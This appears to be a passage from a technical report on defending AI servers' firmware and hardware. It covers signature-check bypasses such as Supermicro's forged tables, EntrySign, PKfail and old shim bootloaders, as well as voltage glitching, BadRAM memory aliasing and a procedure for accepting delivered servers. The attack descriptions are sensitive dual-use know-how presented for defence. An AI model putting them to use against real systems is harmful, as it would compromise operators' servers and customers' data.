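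At start-up, Caliptra's boot ROM checks Caliptra's own firmware much as in the worked example, using SHA-384 and a key hash stored in fuses. A company that buys the chip can require its own signature as well as the manufacturer's, so that a key stolen from the manufacturer isn't enough to get firmware accepted. The first version of Caliptra used ECDSA P-384, with LMS as an option, and the second added ML-DSA-87.

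Caliptra doesn't necessarily check everything that runs on a chip containing it. The first version mainly records hashes of the chip's other firmware, and the chip's own boot ROM still has to verify and load that firmware. The second version can take over more of this work.

The founders all said they intended to put Caliptra in data-centre chips, but public information on finished products is incomplete. ASPEED, which supplies management controllers for many of the world's servers, clearly includes it in its AST2700 controller. The H100 came out before Caliptra's first specification and uses NVIDIA's own design. A buyer who wants Caliptra should ask for the exact chip and Caliptra version, because a supplier can support the project for years before selling a chip that contains it.

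### Supermicro's forged tables

A recent and instructive failure of a signature check occurred in the management controllers of Supermicro servers. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the controller checked an update. It took the public key from the firmware it was already running. It then read a table inside the new image that listed the regions covered by the signature, hashed those regions one after another, and checked an RSA-4096 signature against the result.

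The check could be fooled because whoever supplied the image also supplied the table. Suppose a genuine image has three signed parts, A, B and C. An attacker moves A to a blank area, changes the table to point there and puts hostile code where A used to be. The controller hashes A, B and C in the right order, gets the right hash and accepts the image. At the next start, it runs the hostile code in A's old place.

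NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research Team found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. The fix restricted where the parts could be and which could count as signed, but the controller still used the first table it found. Ivanov, a researcher at the security company Binarly, put a forged table ahead of the genuine one, with a single permitted entry that covered all the genuine content. The controller accepted the forged table, and this bypass became CVE-2025-7937.

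Binarly found the same basic mistake in boards that use a different kind of table, and this flaw was assigned CVE-2025-6198. In a test on one such board, the X13SEM-F, Ivanov changed 512 bytes of the controller's operating system kernel. Supermicro advertised a hardware root of trust for this board, but the root of trust checked only the bootloader at start-up, so the altered kernel ran.

Supermicro rated both flaws 7.2 out of 10, listed more than 90 affected boards and modules for CVE-2025-6198, and said it knew of no attacks that used either. An attacker needs administrator access to the controller, but Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* points out that an attacker could instead trick a real administrator into installing the image.

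The next two fixes also failed. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reports bypassing both, one of them by splitting the table so that a one-byte entry satisfied the new check. Supermicro's third attempt, in January 2026, appears to have worked. On the older boards, the controller now checks that the table it reads is the one the signature covers. On the X13SEM-F, it rejects any table that places a part in an unexpected location.

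Two weaknesses remained. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, and on the X13SEM-F it put the new check in the controller's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control of the controller could skip it. The old check had run in an isolated environment. Hashing the entire image except the signature would have been simpler and would have avoided most of the trouble with forged tables, because there would be no table to forge.

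### EntrySign and AMD's microcode

AMD processors accept a microcode patch only if it has a valid RSA signature. Each patch carries its own public key, and the processor compares a hash of that key with a stored value. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD had used the wrong kind of function for this hash, a flaw they called EntrySign.

The function was AES-CMAC, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to a message. It doesn't protect against anyone who knows the key, because they can construct different inputs with the same output. Every affected processor contained the same key, which the researchers recovered and found to be an example from a NIST publication. They then made their own RSA key that matched AMD's stored value, which let them sign any patch they liked. In one demonstration, they made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time.

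An attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel, and the attacker's patch disappears when the power goes off. The flaw is still a serious problem for confidential computing, which is meant to protect customers from whoever controls the kernel. AMD replaced the function with a secure hash through a microcode update that the server's start-up firmware installs. It also updated its security processor's firmware so that customers could use attestation to check for the fix. AMD first listed processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and later added Zen 5.

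### Test keys left in products

UEFI Secure Boot is more flexible than a single key hash in fuses, so manufacturers can make more mistakes with it. The firmware stores a list of keys and hashes that it accepts and another list that it forbids. Whoever holds the private half of the platform key can authorise changes to both lists, and so can get any bootloader accepted.

American Megatrends (AMI), which writes UEFI firmware for many computer makers, supplied a sample platform key for testing. Its certificate carried the words "DO NOT TRUST", and the makers were supposed to replace the key. In July 2024, Binarly reported finding such test keys in hundreds of models, from companies that included Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro, and called the problem PKfail. Somebody had published the private half of one key on GitHub in a file with a four-character password. To install a proper platform key,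 each manufacturer has to issue a firmware update for each model.

An administrator can check for this by reading the name on the platform key's certificate, so it is one of the easier firmware problems to find. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on misconfigured Secure Boot in December 2025 (Collins, 2025, *NSA Releases Guidance to Mitigate UEFI Secure Boot Vulnerabilities*). Ivanov found in September 2025 that the newest firmware for the X13SEM-F also still used test keys to check parts of the management controller's start-up.

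### Stolen certificates and old bootloaders

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its code-signing certificates and their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because of a compatibility rule for old certificates. Within days, criminals were using the certificates to sign hacking tools. Administrators could block them through a Windows security policy.

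The two certificates were for Windows software. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the keys for GPU firmware, which would have been much harder to replace. Microsoft can add a stolen certificate to a blocklist in its next update, but a boot ROM that trusts only one key will keep accepting firmware signed with that key for the life of the chip, even after the key is stolen. Caliptra has room for several manufacturer keys, with fuses that disable them one at a time.

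Attackers can also bypass Secure Boot without stealing anything, by using old signed code that has known bugs. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security bugs, describes one such case, VU#616257, in *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026). Shim is a small bootloader that Microsoft signs so that Linux can start on machines with Secure Boot. The project fixed several bugs in shim, but companies that had made their own versions often didn't adopt the fixes, and nobody added the old copies to the forbidden list.

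Martin Smolar of ESET found the vulnerable copies, and CERT/CC published a list of eleven in June 2026. One came from the exam system of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. A server can be at risk even if it has never used any of these products. An attacker with administrator rights can copy an old shim onto it, and the firmware accepts the shim because Microsoft signed it. The attacker's code then runs before the operating system and its security software start.

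The fix is to add the eleven hashes to the forbidden list, but a mistake in the list can stop machines from starting. CERT/CC therefore advises administrators to install the new bootloaders and accepted keys before updating the forbidden list. An operator with thousands of GPU servers has to test each server model before sending out the update, and every server stays exposed until it has the new list.

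In September 2026, CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) reported a way around Secure Boot that needs no bad signature. Some manufacturers leave the UEFI Shell, a command-line tool for technicians, on the flash chip. The shell can write directly to memory, including the values that control Secure Boot. Many versions of the firmware remove the shell from the start-up menu when Secure Boot is on. Stas Lyakhov of the security company Eclypsium found that an attacker could get past this safeguard by creating several menu entries for the shell. The corrected firmware removes all matching entries, according to the computer maker GIGABYTE, but leaving the shell out of the product would have been safer.

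Binarly (2026) lists further recent failures of Secure Boot, including two signed modules with vulnerabilities and a faulty forbidden list.

### Has the mathematics ever failed?

Supermicro's controllers misread the image, computer makers shipped test keys, NVIDIA lost private keys, and nobody revoked the old shims. None of these cases involved factoring an RSA key or breaking SHA-2. EntrySign comes closest to a mathematical break, since the researchers found matching inputs, but AMD had used the function for a purpose its designers never intended. Moving from 3,072-bit keys to 4,096-bit ones would have prevented none of these failures, so a limited security budget is best spent checking how a device reads its images, who holds the signing keys and how quickly the supplier can revoke them.

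Google DeepMind's results from November 2026 are a harder test of this conclusion. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1024-bit RSA with less computation. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and puts the reduction in computation at a factor of 3.5.

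The forgery method seems poorly suited to attacking firmware. If the queries must go to the device that holds the signing key, an attacker sending 1,000 a second would need about 46 days. A manufacturer that signs a few hundred images a year ought to notice the queries.

Factoring is the bigger worry, because the attacker needs only the public key and no contact with the manufacturer. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle GPUs to factor RSA-896, a well-known 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) says the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

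The standard formula for the best known factoring method gives a rough estimate of how much computation it would take to factor larger keys. A 1024-bit key would be about 30 times harder than RSA-896, which means around 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs. Large AI companies and some governments have far more GPUs than that. The estimate ignores memory, which becomes a bottleneck, but it also ignores DeepMind's improvement. A 2048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years.

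The mathematics behind signature keys of the size that current products should use has not been broken, but the smaller keys that NIST stopped allowing for new signatures after 2013 are becoming breakable. A device with a 1024-bit key in its boot ROM has this weakness, and no update can fix it.

Newer schemes can fail faster. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours on a scheme that had been through two years of expert review. An attacker on the smallest test version now needs roughly 2^38 operations to find a secret key instead of 2^64, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it. The damage was small because HAWK was only a candidate, but a chip maker that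 had already built it into a boot ROM would have had to replace the chips.

At the end of November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim. A few days later, experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

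### Choosing an algorithm that nobody can replace

A boot ROM can't switch to a new signature algorithm in an update, as a web browser can. If a company finishes a chip in 2027 and sells it until 2030, and customers run it for six years, the algorithm has to resist forgery until 2036. Updating the later stages doesn't help much, because an attacker who can forge a signature that the boot ROM accepts controls everything that runs after it.

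Quantum computers threaten signatures differently from encryption. A spy can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while devices still trust the key. Most software can switch to new keys before quantum computers can forge signatures, but a boot ROM can't, because it is fixed when the chip is made.

CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, gives manufacturers two main choices. According to Stern (2026), ML-DSA-87 is the general signature algorithm, and LMS or the similar scheme XMSS is for software and firmware.

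LMS relies only on a hash function, so cautious engineers like it for boot ROMs. In the version from the worked example, the signer hashes the image down to 192 bits and splits the result into 48 four-bit digits, then adds three more digits as a checksum. Each of the 51 digits has its own secret number. To sign a digit of 5, the signer hashes that digit's secret five times and publishes the result. The device hashes it ten more times, for a total of 15, and combines the 51 end values into one hash. It then combines that hash with 15 more from the signature, working up a tree to the single value at the top, which is the main part of the public key.

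A forger could make a digit larger by hashing a published value forward, but that lowers the checksum, and lowering a checksum digit would require running the hash function backwards. The 51 values take up 1,224 bytes, the path up the tree takes up 360, and labels and a random value take up the other 36.

However, each set of secrets is safe for only one signature. If the manufacturer restores its signing machine from a backup and reuses a set, an attacker can combine the two signatures to forge a third. A company that signs 50 firmware images a month would take over 50 years to use up the 32,768 signatures. But it must record every used set without a mistake, which is hard, particularly across two data centres. Given how companies have handled their other keys, accidental reuse is a real risk.

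ML-DSA has no such counter, but its mathematics is newer, and in late November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against the family of lattices it uses. A group of outside cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that ML-DSA is not broken. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break its smallest version. The attack's advantage grows with one parameter of the lattice, which ML-DSA fixes at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises companies that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now.

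CIRG expects the attack to improve, though perhaps not enough to matter in practice. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems whose schemes can be replaced quickly. The schemes in a boot ROM can't be replaced quickly, so the first two recommendations matter more there.

A hybrid boot ROM would require two signatures, for instance ECDSA P-384 and LMS, or LMS and ML-DSA-87. Both must be valid, because a device that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker scheme. ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 signatures together take only 4,723 bytes, or 0.03% of a 16 MiB image. The main drawbacks are the additional code in the ROM, which nobody can correct later, and a second key for the manufacturer to manage.

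The US government has set several overlapping deadlines:

- From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems generally has to comply with CNSA 2.0. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA urged operators in December to speed up ahead of this date.
- By 2030, firmware signing for those systems must use LMS or XMSS, according to trackr.live's *CNSA 2.0 and the PQC Migration Reality Check for 2026*, although the NSA also accepts ML-DSA-87.
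- By the end of 2030, every system at the US Department of War must support quantum-resistant algorithms or face retirement, and by the end of 2031 it must use them, under the DoW strategy.
- By 2031, civilian agencies must move the digital signatures on their most important systems, and by 2035 they must finish the whole migration. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, trace these dates to an executive order of June 2026.

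NIST published its final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at all approved key sizes after 2030.

These rules don't bind private AI companies directly, but they will shape what those companies can buy, because chip makers are unlikely to design separate boot ROMs for government customers. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), a post from a company that sells cryptographic software, lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the NSA's top priorities. The agency suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA-3072, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. It also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to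 *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One example is a server whose boot ROM can verify only RSA or ECDSA. Buyers can ask the manufacturer which algorithms the boot ROM supports before they sign the contract.

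## Protecting firmware from someone who can touch the hardware

A boot ROM with well-chosen algorithms can still accept hostile firmware if an attacker has physical access to the board. The attacker might be a courier who has a crate overnight, a technician in a repair shop, or the operator of a hostile data centre. The courier and the technician have to return the machine looking normal, so they mostly alter the contents of chips or add something small, whereas the operator can leave wires and extra circuit boards attached for years.

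### Rewriting the flash chip

A flash chip is usually a separate part with exposed metal contacts, and it accepts write commands from whatever is connected to them. An attacker who connects to the chip directly bypasses the processor, so the operating system's permissions don't apply. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used a flash programmer costing about $12 to change the firmware on a Supermicro server board.

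Secure boot is the main defence, and one experiment shows it working. Researchers flipped a single bit in the copy of AMD's public key on the flash chip, choosing a bit that didn't affect the key's ability to check signatures, so that only the comparison with the hash in the boot ROM could fail. The comparison failed as intended. AMD's security processor read the key and then stopped reading the flash chip, so the server didn't start.

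Secure boot prevents altered firmware from running, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from writing it to the device. An attacker who only wants to disable the server therefore succeeds unless the server has a spare copy of the firmware. The attacker can also write back an old signed version if the device has no rollback protection.

Settings are another gap, because they change during normal use and the manufacturer can't sign them along with the code. On many servers they include the list of keys that UEFI Secure Boot accepts. The firmware protects this list from software, but someone with a flash programmer can often add a key to it directly. Measured boot would record the changed list.

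### Swapping the contents between check and use

If a boot ROM copies firmware into the chip's internal memory before checking it, an attacker can't defeat the check by swapping the firmware on the flash chip afterwards. But internal memory is small, and later stages of firmware may not fit or may not stay there.

In 2019 the researchers Peter Bosch and Trammell Hudson got altered code past Boot Guard, Intel's version of secure boot. The processor checked the initial firmware in its cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. Later in the start-up, after the firmware had stopped using the cache to hold that code, the processor fetched some of it from the flash chip again. Bosch and Hudson connected a device that imitated the flash chip and supplied genuine code for the first read and altered code for the second.

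The developers of the open-source code behind most UEFI firmware responded by copying the checked code into main memory and running it from there. Changing the flash chip after the check then no longer affects the code that runs, but main memory is also outside the processor, and an attacker with the board can reach it. Hasan's proposed lock for GPU firmware has a similar limit, because it can't stop someone from altering the signals between a processor and its memory.

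### Disturbing the voltage during the signature check

A processor works correctly only within a certain range of voltages. A very short dip in voltage, called a glitch, can make it skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. If that happens while the boot ROM is checking a key or signature, the chip may accept hostile firmware even though the ROM has no bug. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this as the most common physical attack on secure boot.

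Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the security processor in three generations of AMD's EPYC server chips. They put their own public key and firmware on the flash chip and connected a $30 microcontroller to the wires the processor uses to set its supply voltage. Flash traffic paused after the processor read the key, which showed when the processor was checking it, and the microcontroller lowered the voltage at that moment.

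Almost every attempt failed, but a failure required only a restart, and the microcontroller could make about 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. On the newest of the three chips, about one attempt in 775 worked with the best settings, and the average time to success was 46.5 minutes. On the oldest chip, the average was 13.5 minutes. Buhren and Krachenfels prepared the newest system for the attack in under four hours.

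The security processor then ran whatever they had signed, which gave them control of the encryption that protects virtual machines (separate simulated computers that share one server). On a chip of the middle generation, their firmware overrode a customer's ban on debugging and decrypted the virtual machine's memory. The customer's attestation check would still have passed, because the hash in the report covered the virtual machine and not the altered firmware.

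They also extracted the secrets from which the chips derive the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker could therefore buy one suitable processor, attack it at home and use its keys to deceive a customer whose data is on a server elsewhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

The technique has become easier since then. *faulTPM* (2023) applied it to a Lenovo laptop without soldering. *GlitchLab* (2026) automates the search for timings and voltages that work on small embedded devices, without source code or results from earlier attacks on the same chip.

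Nobody has publicly used a glitch to defeat the signature check on a data-centre GPU. In one of the closest results, researchers glitched NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor used in Tesla's Autopilot, and re-enabled a factory test bootloader that fuses had switched off. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes another, called "overdrive", in which software on the host sets a GPU's voltage and frequency outside their specified range. This caused random errors in the GPU's calculations, and a later version made an image classifier give wrong answers.

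The survey points out that well-trained models tolerate such errors much better than encryption does. A signature check is also fragile, since one wrong comparison can be enough to defeat it. A glitch could therefore plausibly work on a GPU's security processor, but the overdrive results don't show this, because the faults affected the circuits that run models, not the start-up code.

Chip makers have several defences, all of them partial:

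- A monitor on the chip can detect a dip and stop the processor. NVIDIA has patented a design in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies watch one another's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels think this is promising but warn that some dips may have a shape that the monitor misses.
- Encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator doesn't help much, because the attacker can replace the regulator.
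- Moving the regulator inside the chip makes the power supply harder to reach, but an attacker can cause similar errors with electromagnetic pulses.
- The boot ROM can repeat the check. If two glitches had independent odds of one in 775, both would succeed about once in 600,000 attempts, which would take 23 days instead of 46 minutes. In practice the odds aren't independent, since a setting that defeats the first check may well defeat the second.

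A buyer whose threat model includes a hostile operator should ask NVIDIA whether the H100 or B300 has any of these defences.

### Exploiting a flaw in the boot ROM

In April 2018, independent researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. Like many chips, the Tegra X1 has a recovery mode that accepts software over USB when a device can't start normally. The boot ROM copied incoming data into memory without properly limiting its length. Data that was too long overwrote the address the processor would jump to next, so it ran the attacker's code before checking any signature.

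No update could fix this, because the boot ROM can enter recovery mode without running any code from the flash chip. The factory could use a set of fuses in the Tegra X1 to make small corrections to the ROM, but nobody could add corrections after a device left the factory. Nintendo had already sold more than 14 million consoles. It fixed later ones during production, but the earlier ones will always have the flaw.

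The next chip, the Tegra X2, didn't have this flaw but had another in the same recovery mode. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, a researcher named Katze glitched the processor of a Magic Leap headset to copy out the boot ROM, and found the flaw by studying the copy. The flaw could let anyone with access to a USB port bypass secure boot on any device with that chip, including Tesla's Autopilot computer. The glitch was difficult but was needed on only one device, so keeping the boot ROM secret protects it only until someone extracts a copy.

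A manufacturer can reduce the risk by having outsiders review the ROM before production and by disabling recovery mode with a fuse in finished products. Once the chips are in use, the owner can only replace them or keep people away from the ports.

Petrie and Aarne discuss tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures for AI accelerators. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, which is enough if the owner inspects it and can act on the result. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the accelerator when it detects an intrusion. This is needed in a hostile data centre, where the operator won't report a broken seal. The main drawbacks are false alarms that destroy expensive hardware, harder repairs and possible trouble with cooling. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also call for tamper protection around an accelerator's compute cores and memory.

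### BadRAM: a memory module with a false size

The attacks described so far replace code or interfere with the checks on it. BadRAM, published in December 2024, instead defeated AMD's memory protection by changing a few bytes of data on a memory module.

A memory module records its size in a configuration EEPROM called the SPD chip. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) explains how a team from universities in Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham altered this record with about $10 of equipment, mainly a Raspberry Pi Pico. The industry standard requires manufacturers to lock the relevant part of the chip, but also requires that someone with physical access be able to unlock it.

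Suppose a 16 GB memory module reports a capacity of 32 GB. The processor then uses one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignores the extra bit. In a simplified layout, the addresses at 3 GB and 19 GB reach the same memory cells. The processor treats them as different places, so a rule that forbids writing at 3 GB doesn't stop anyone from changing the same data through 19 GB. Engineers call the second address an alias.

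AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of its protection for virtual machines, encrypts each virtual machine's memory. The encryption can't detect when somebody puts an old encrypted value back in the same place, so SEV-SNP also uses address-based rules that forbid the server's own software from writing there. Intel's original SGX protection could detect old values cryptographically, but it covered only 128 or 256 MB and slowed programs by up to 14%. AMD's rules can protect far larger memories with much lower overhead, but they work reliably only if each address leads to the correct memory location.

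With an alias, the team could forge the evidence that a customer uses to decide whether to trust a virtual machine:

- The attacker starts the customer's genuine virtual machine. AMD's security processor hashes its starting contents and stores the hash in encrypted memory, where the attacker copies it without being able to read it.
- The attacker starts the virtual machine again, this time with a back door, and the security processor stores a different hash.
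- Through the alias, the attacker writes the old encrypted hash over the new one.

The attestation report then contains the hash of the genuine version. In the team's demonstration, the customer's side accepted the report and sent the key for decrypting a disk, and the back door passed that key to the attacker.

The attacker needs administrator rights on the server and one-time access to one memory module. A dishonest employee or someone in the supply chain could alter the module, leaving no extra hardware for an inspector to find.

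Intel's newer protections check for aliases at start-up. With altered modules, one of the team's Intel servers failed to boot when the protected area was large enough to contain aliases. Another booted but would not start any protected environment. On the original SGX, the attack revealed where a program was writing but not what it wrote.

AMD's fix adds a similar check. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors and rates the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, at 5.3 out of 10. A server needs updates to both its start-up firmware and its SEV firmware. Attestation reports then include a bit named ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, which is set when the check has finished and found no aliases. Customers should reject any report in which this bit is not set. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock the SPD chip.

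The check can be quick. Wilke explains that it can test each address bit separately by writing a value at one address and reading from another that differs only in that bit. A terabyte of memory has about 40 address bits, so this takes around 40 tests instead of a pass over the whole memory.

BadRAM is the clearest case of a memory device giving false information about itself, because nothing else in the machine has to be wrong. The processor's firmware is genuine, all signatures are valid and the module stores data correctly, but the start-up code accepts an unsigned record of the module's size. A malicious hard drive, by contrast, runs hostile code that an investigator might find. Even if the record had to be signed, an attacker could copy a signed record from a larger module unless the signature was tied to the individual part. Testing the module's actual size is more reliable than authenticating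 the record.

This problem also matters to owners of accelerators. The H100 and B300 have memory in the same package as the GPU, with no removable modules. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's protected environment. An attacker who breaks that environment therefore also breaks part of the GPU's protection.

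### Attacks that followed BadRAM

Two attacks from August 2026 create aliases using only software. In *Download More RAM*, Collins, Chothia and colleagues (2026) used such aliases to defeat the strongest protections in Windows. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) reports that Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sell at least one line of consumer modules with no lock on the SPD chip. Microsoft's April 2026 update stops the current form of the attack on machines with Secure Boot enabled, though Collins and colleagues call the fix partial. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Arm processors, where the attacker doesn't need control of the kernel.

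These results matter less for servers that use properly locked modules. The server modules in Wilke's published comparison were all locked, and Corsair now offers a tool to lock modules already sold. An operator can check that each module is locked before putting it into service.

A start-up check for aliases has the same weakness as Boot Guard, because the memory can change after the check. Wilke warned of this, and in 2025 much of the same team demonstrated it with an attack called Battering RAM, which uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. The interposer passes signals through unchanged during start-up, so the check finds nothing. It can then be switched to redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). TechRadar confirms that this gets around both Intel's and AMD's checks.

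KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace, but anyone who opens the server while the interposer is in place could see it at the memory sockets. The published version works only with DDR4 memory, and current AI servers use the newer DDR5, but another team built a DDR5 interposer for an attack called TEE.fail.

The researchers told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM. Intel said that a memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors can offer additional protection. AMD plans no mitigation because it considers the attack outside its threat model, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). So a customer who rents a server from an untrusted operator has no technical remedy from AMD for this inexpensive attack.

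### What workshops do with graphics cards

Workshops, many of them in China, sell graphics cards that they have modified to hold more memory. The work resembles a physical attack, though the customers want the change. The best-known example is the GeForce RTX 4090, which NVIDIA sold with 24 GB and the workshops sell with 48 GB, mainly for running AI models. A technician removes the GPU, solders it to a new board with room for 24 memory chips instead of 12, and installs a VBIOS that supports the larger size. US export rules on better chips add to the demand.

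The trade is good evidence of workshops' skill, because customers would soon return a card with faulty memory. Skilled repairers evidently move GPUs to other boards routinely. A buyer should therefore assume that someone who has a server for a few days could neatly replace a flash chip or a voltage regulator.

The trade also shows where signature checks work. Before about 2016, hobbyists could edit an NVIDIA card's VBIOS, and fraudsters did the same to make old cards report the name and memory size of newer ones. NVIDIA's later cards check the VBIOS's signature and reject an edited one. There is no public evidence that any workshop has run its own code on a modern GPU's security processor.

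However, the checks didn't stop owners from installing a genuine VBIOS made for a different card. NVIDIA's update tool blocked some of these combinations, but the tool runs on the owner's PC, and in 2023 hobbyists released alternatives that bypassed the block. The checks also don't cover the small resistors that identify a GPU's memory chips. The firmware relies on these resistors even though their settings, like the record on an SPD chip, are unsigned. In 2021 a modder known as VIK-on doubled the memory of an RTX 3070 by changing the chips and the resistors while keeping the original VBIOS.

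How the 48 GB cards pass the signature check is not well documented. The most likely explanation is that they use a leaked VBIOS that NVIDIA had signed, but some of the settings may also be outside the signed area. Either would be less serious than a broken signature check, because the workshop could choose among NVIDIA's configurations but couldn't write new code.

The same modification wouldn't work on an H100, whose memory is inside the GPU package. But the trade illustrates a limit of attestation. A key in a GPU's fuses identifies the chip, and the chip keeps that identity when someone moves it to another board.

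### Accepting a delivered server

Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection, tamper detection and checks for counterfeit parts. To make these checks on a new server, the buyer needs the seal numbers, photographs of the boards, a parts list and the reference values for the firmware. The manufacturer should send these separately from the machine, because an attacker who controls the delivery could otherwise replace them too.

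| Step | What the buyer does | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | Compares seal numbers and photographs with the manufacturer's record | Tampering before sealing; good forgeries; seals that someone lifted and replaced |
| Board inspection | With the power off, compares each board with photographs or a trusted machine, especially around memory sockets, flash chips and voltage regulators | Changes inside chips; altered data; substitute parts that look the same; anything under a heat sink |
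| Flash read-out | Reads the flash chips with an external programmer and compares hashes of the code with the reference values | Boot ROMs and fuses; firmware in drives and other parts that can't be read; settings with no reference value |
| Reflashing | Writes a signed image from the manufacturer, after checking it on a separate computer | Everything the programmer can't reach; added hardware; bugs in the official firmware |
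| First attestation | Sends a fresh random number, then checks the signed reply, the certificates and the hashes | Parts that don't support attestation; stolen signing keys; an interposer that is still inactive |

The buyer inspects a server before starting it for the first time because hostile firmware may hide or erase evidence once it runs. The buyer also copies the contents of the flash chips before reflashing them. Without that copy, nobody can find out what an overwritten implant did or which other servers to check.

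An external programmer connected directly to the flash chip is better than the server's own update tool for both reading and rewriting firmware. An implant like iLOBleed can't fake an update made this way. But a device that imitates a flash chip could return the genuine image to the programmer and an altered one at start-up. Replacing the chip with a new one from another supplier would remove this risk, but it would require soldering on an expensive board and probably void the warranty.

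Few buyers could do this for every part of a DGX B300, because many of the chips are hard to reach. A reasonable compromise is to use the programmer on the chips that hold the UEFI and management controller firmware, since these control the most, and NVIDIA's tools for the rest. Buyers can also order network cards and drives separately, so that an attacker has to intercept two deliveries.

Memory modules need a separate check because the seals, board inspection and flash comparison don't cover the SPD chip, so a BadRAM module would pass all three. The buyer should compare the size in each SPD record with the part number printed on the module and confirm that the lock is on. On an AMD server, the first attestation should also show that the alias check has finished. The buyer should record each device's identity at this stage to be able to detect a later swap of a GPU or processor.

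A large buyer who inspects only a sample of servers can miss the ones an attacker has altered. If ten servers in a delivery of 1,000 have been altered, inspecting 50 at random would miss all ten about 60% of the time, even if the inspection detects every altered server it examines. The buyer would have to inspect about 260 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or 950 if only one server had been altered. Buyers can use a script to run attestation and the SPD check on every machine, and reserve sampling for slow steps such as removing heat sinks to look at the boards.

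The buyer should repeat the procedure whenever a board returns from repair, because the repair shop has had the same opportunity to tamper with it as the courier, with better tools and a legitimate reason to open the case.

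## Securing the management controller

Someone with a flash programmer can change a server's firmware or start-up settings in a few minutes alone with the machine, and anyone who logs in to its management controller can often make the same changes remotely. The controller is the usual remote route to a server's firmware because it has its own network connection and passwords and is wired to most of the board.

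### What the controller can reach

*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk by the founder of the security company runZero, explains that the controller keeps its firmware, settings and user accounts on its own flash chip. The controller runs on standby power, so it stops only when someone unplugs the server. One login lets a user control the server remotely, update firmware and start the server from a virtual drive.

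Some controllers can also read the server's main memory, which model weights pass through on their way to the GPUs. In 2019, researchers used HPE's iLO 4 controller to read encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. Newer hardware is harder to exploit this way. The DEF CON version of Moore's *Lights Out* reports that one route through the widely used ASPEED AST2600 chip allows writing to the server's memory but not reading it.

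The controller either has its own network port or shares the server's. On a shared port, the switch applies the rules written for the server to the controller as well. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) explains how sharing a port exposes controllers by accident. After a configuration reset or an error, a controller can request an address on whatever network the cable leads to, which may be the public internet.

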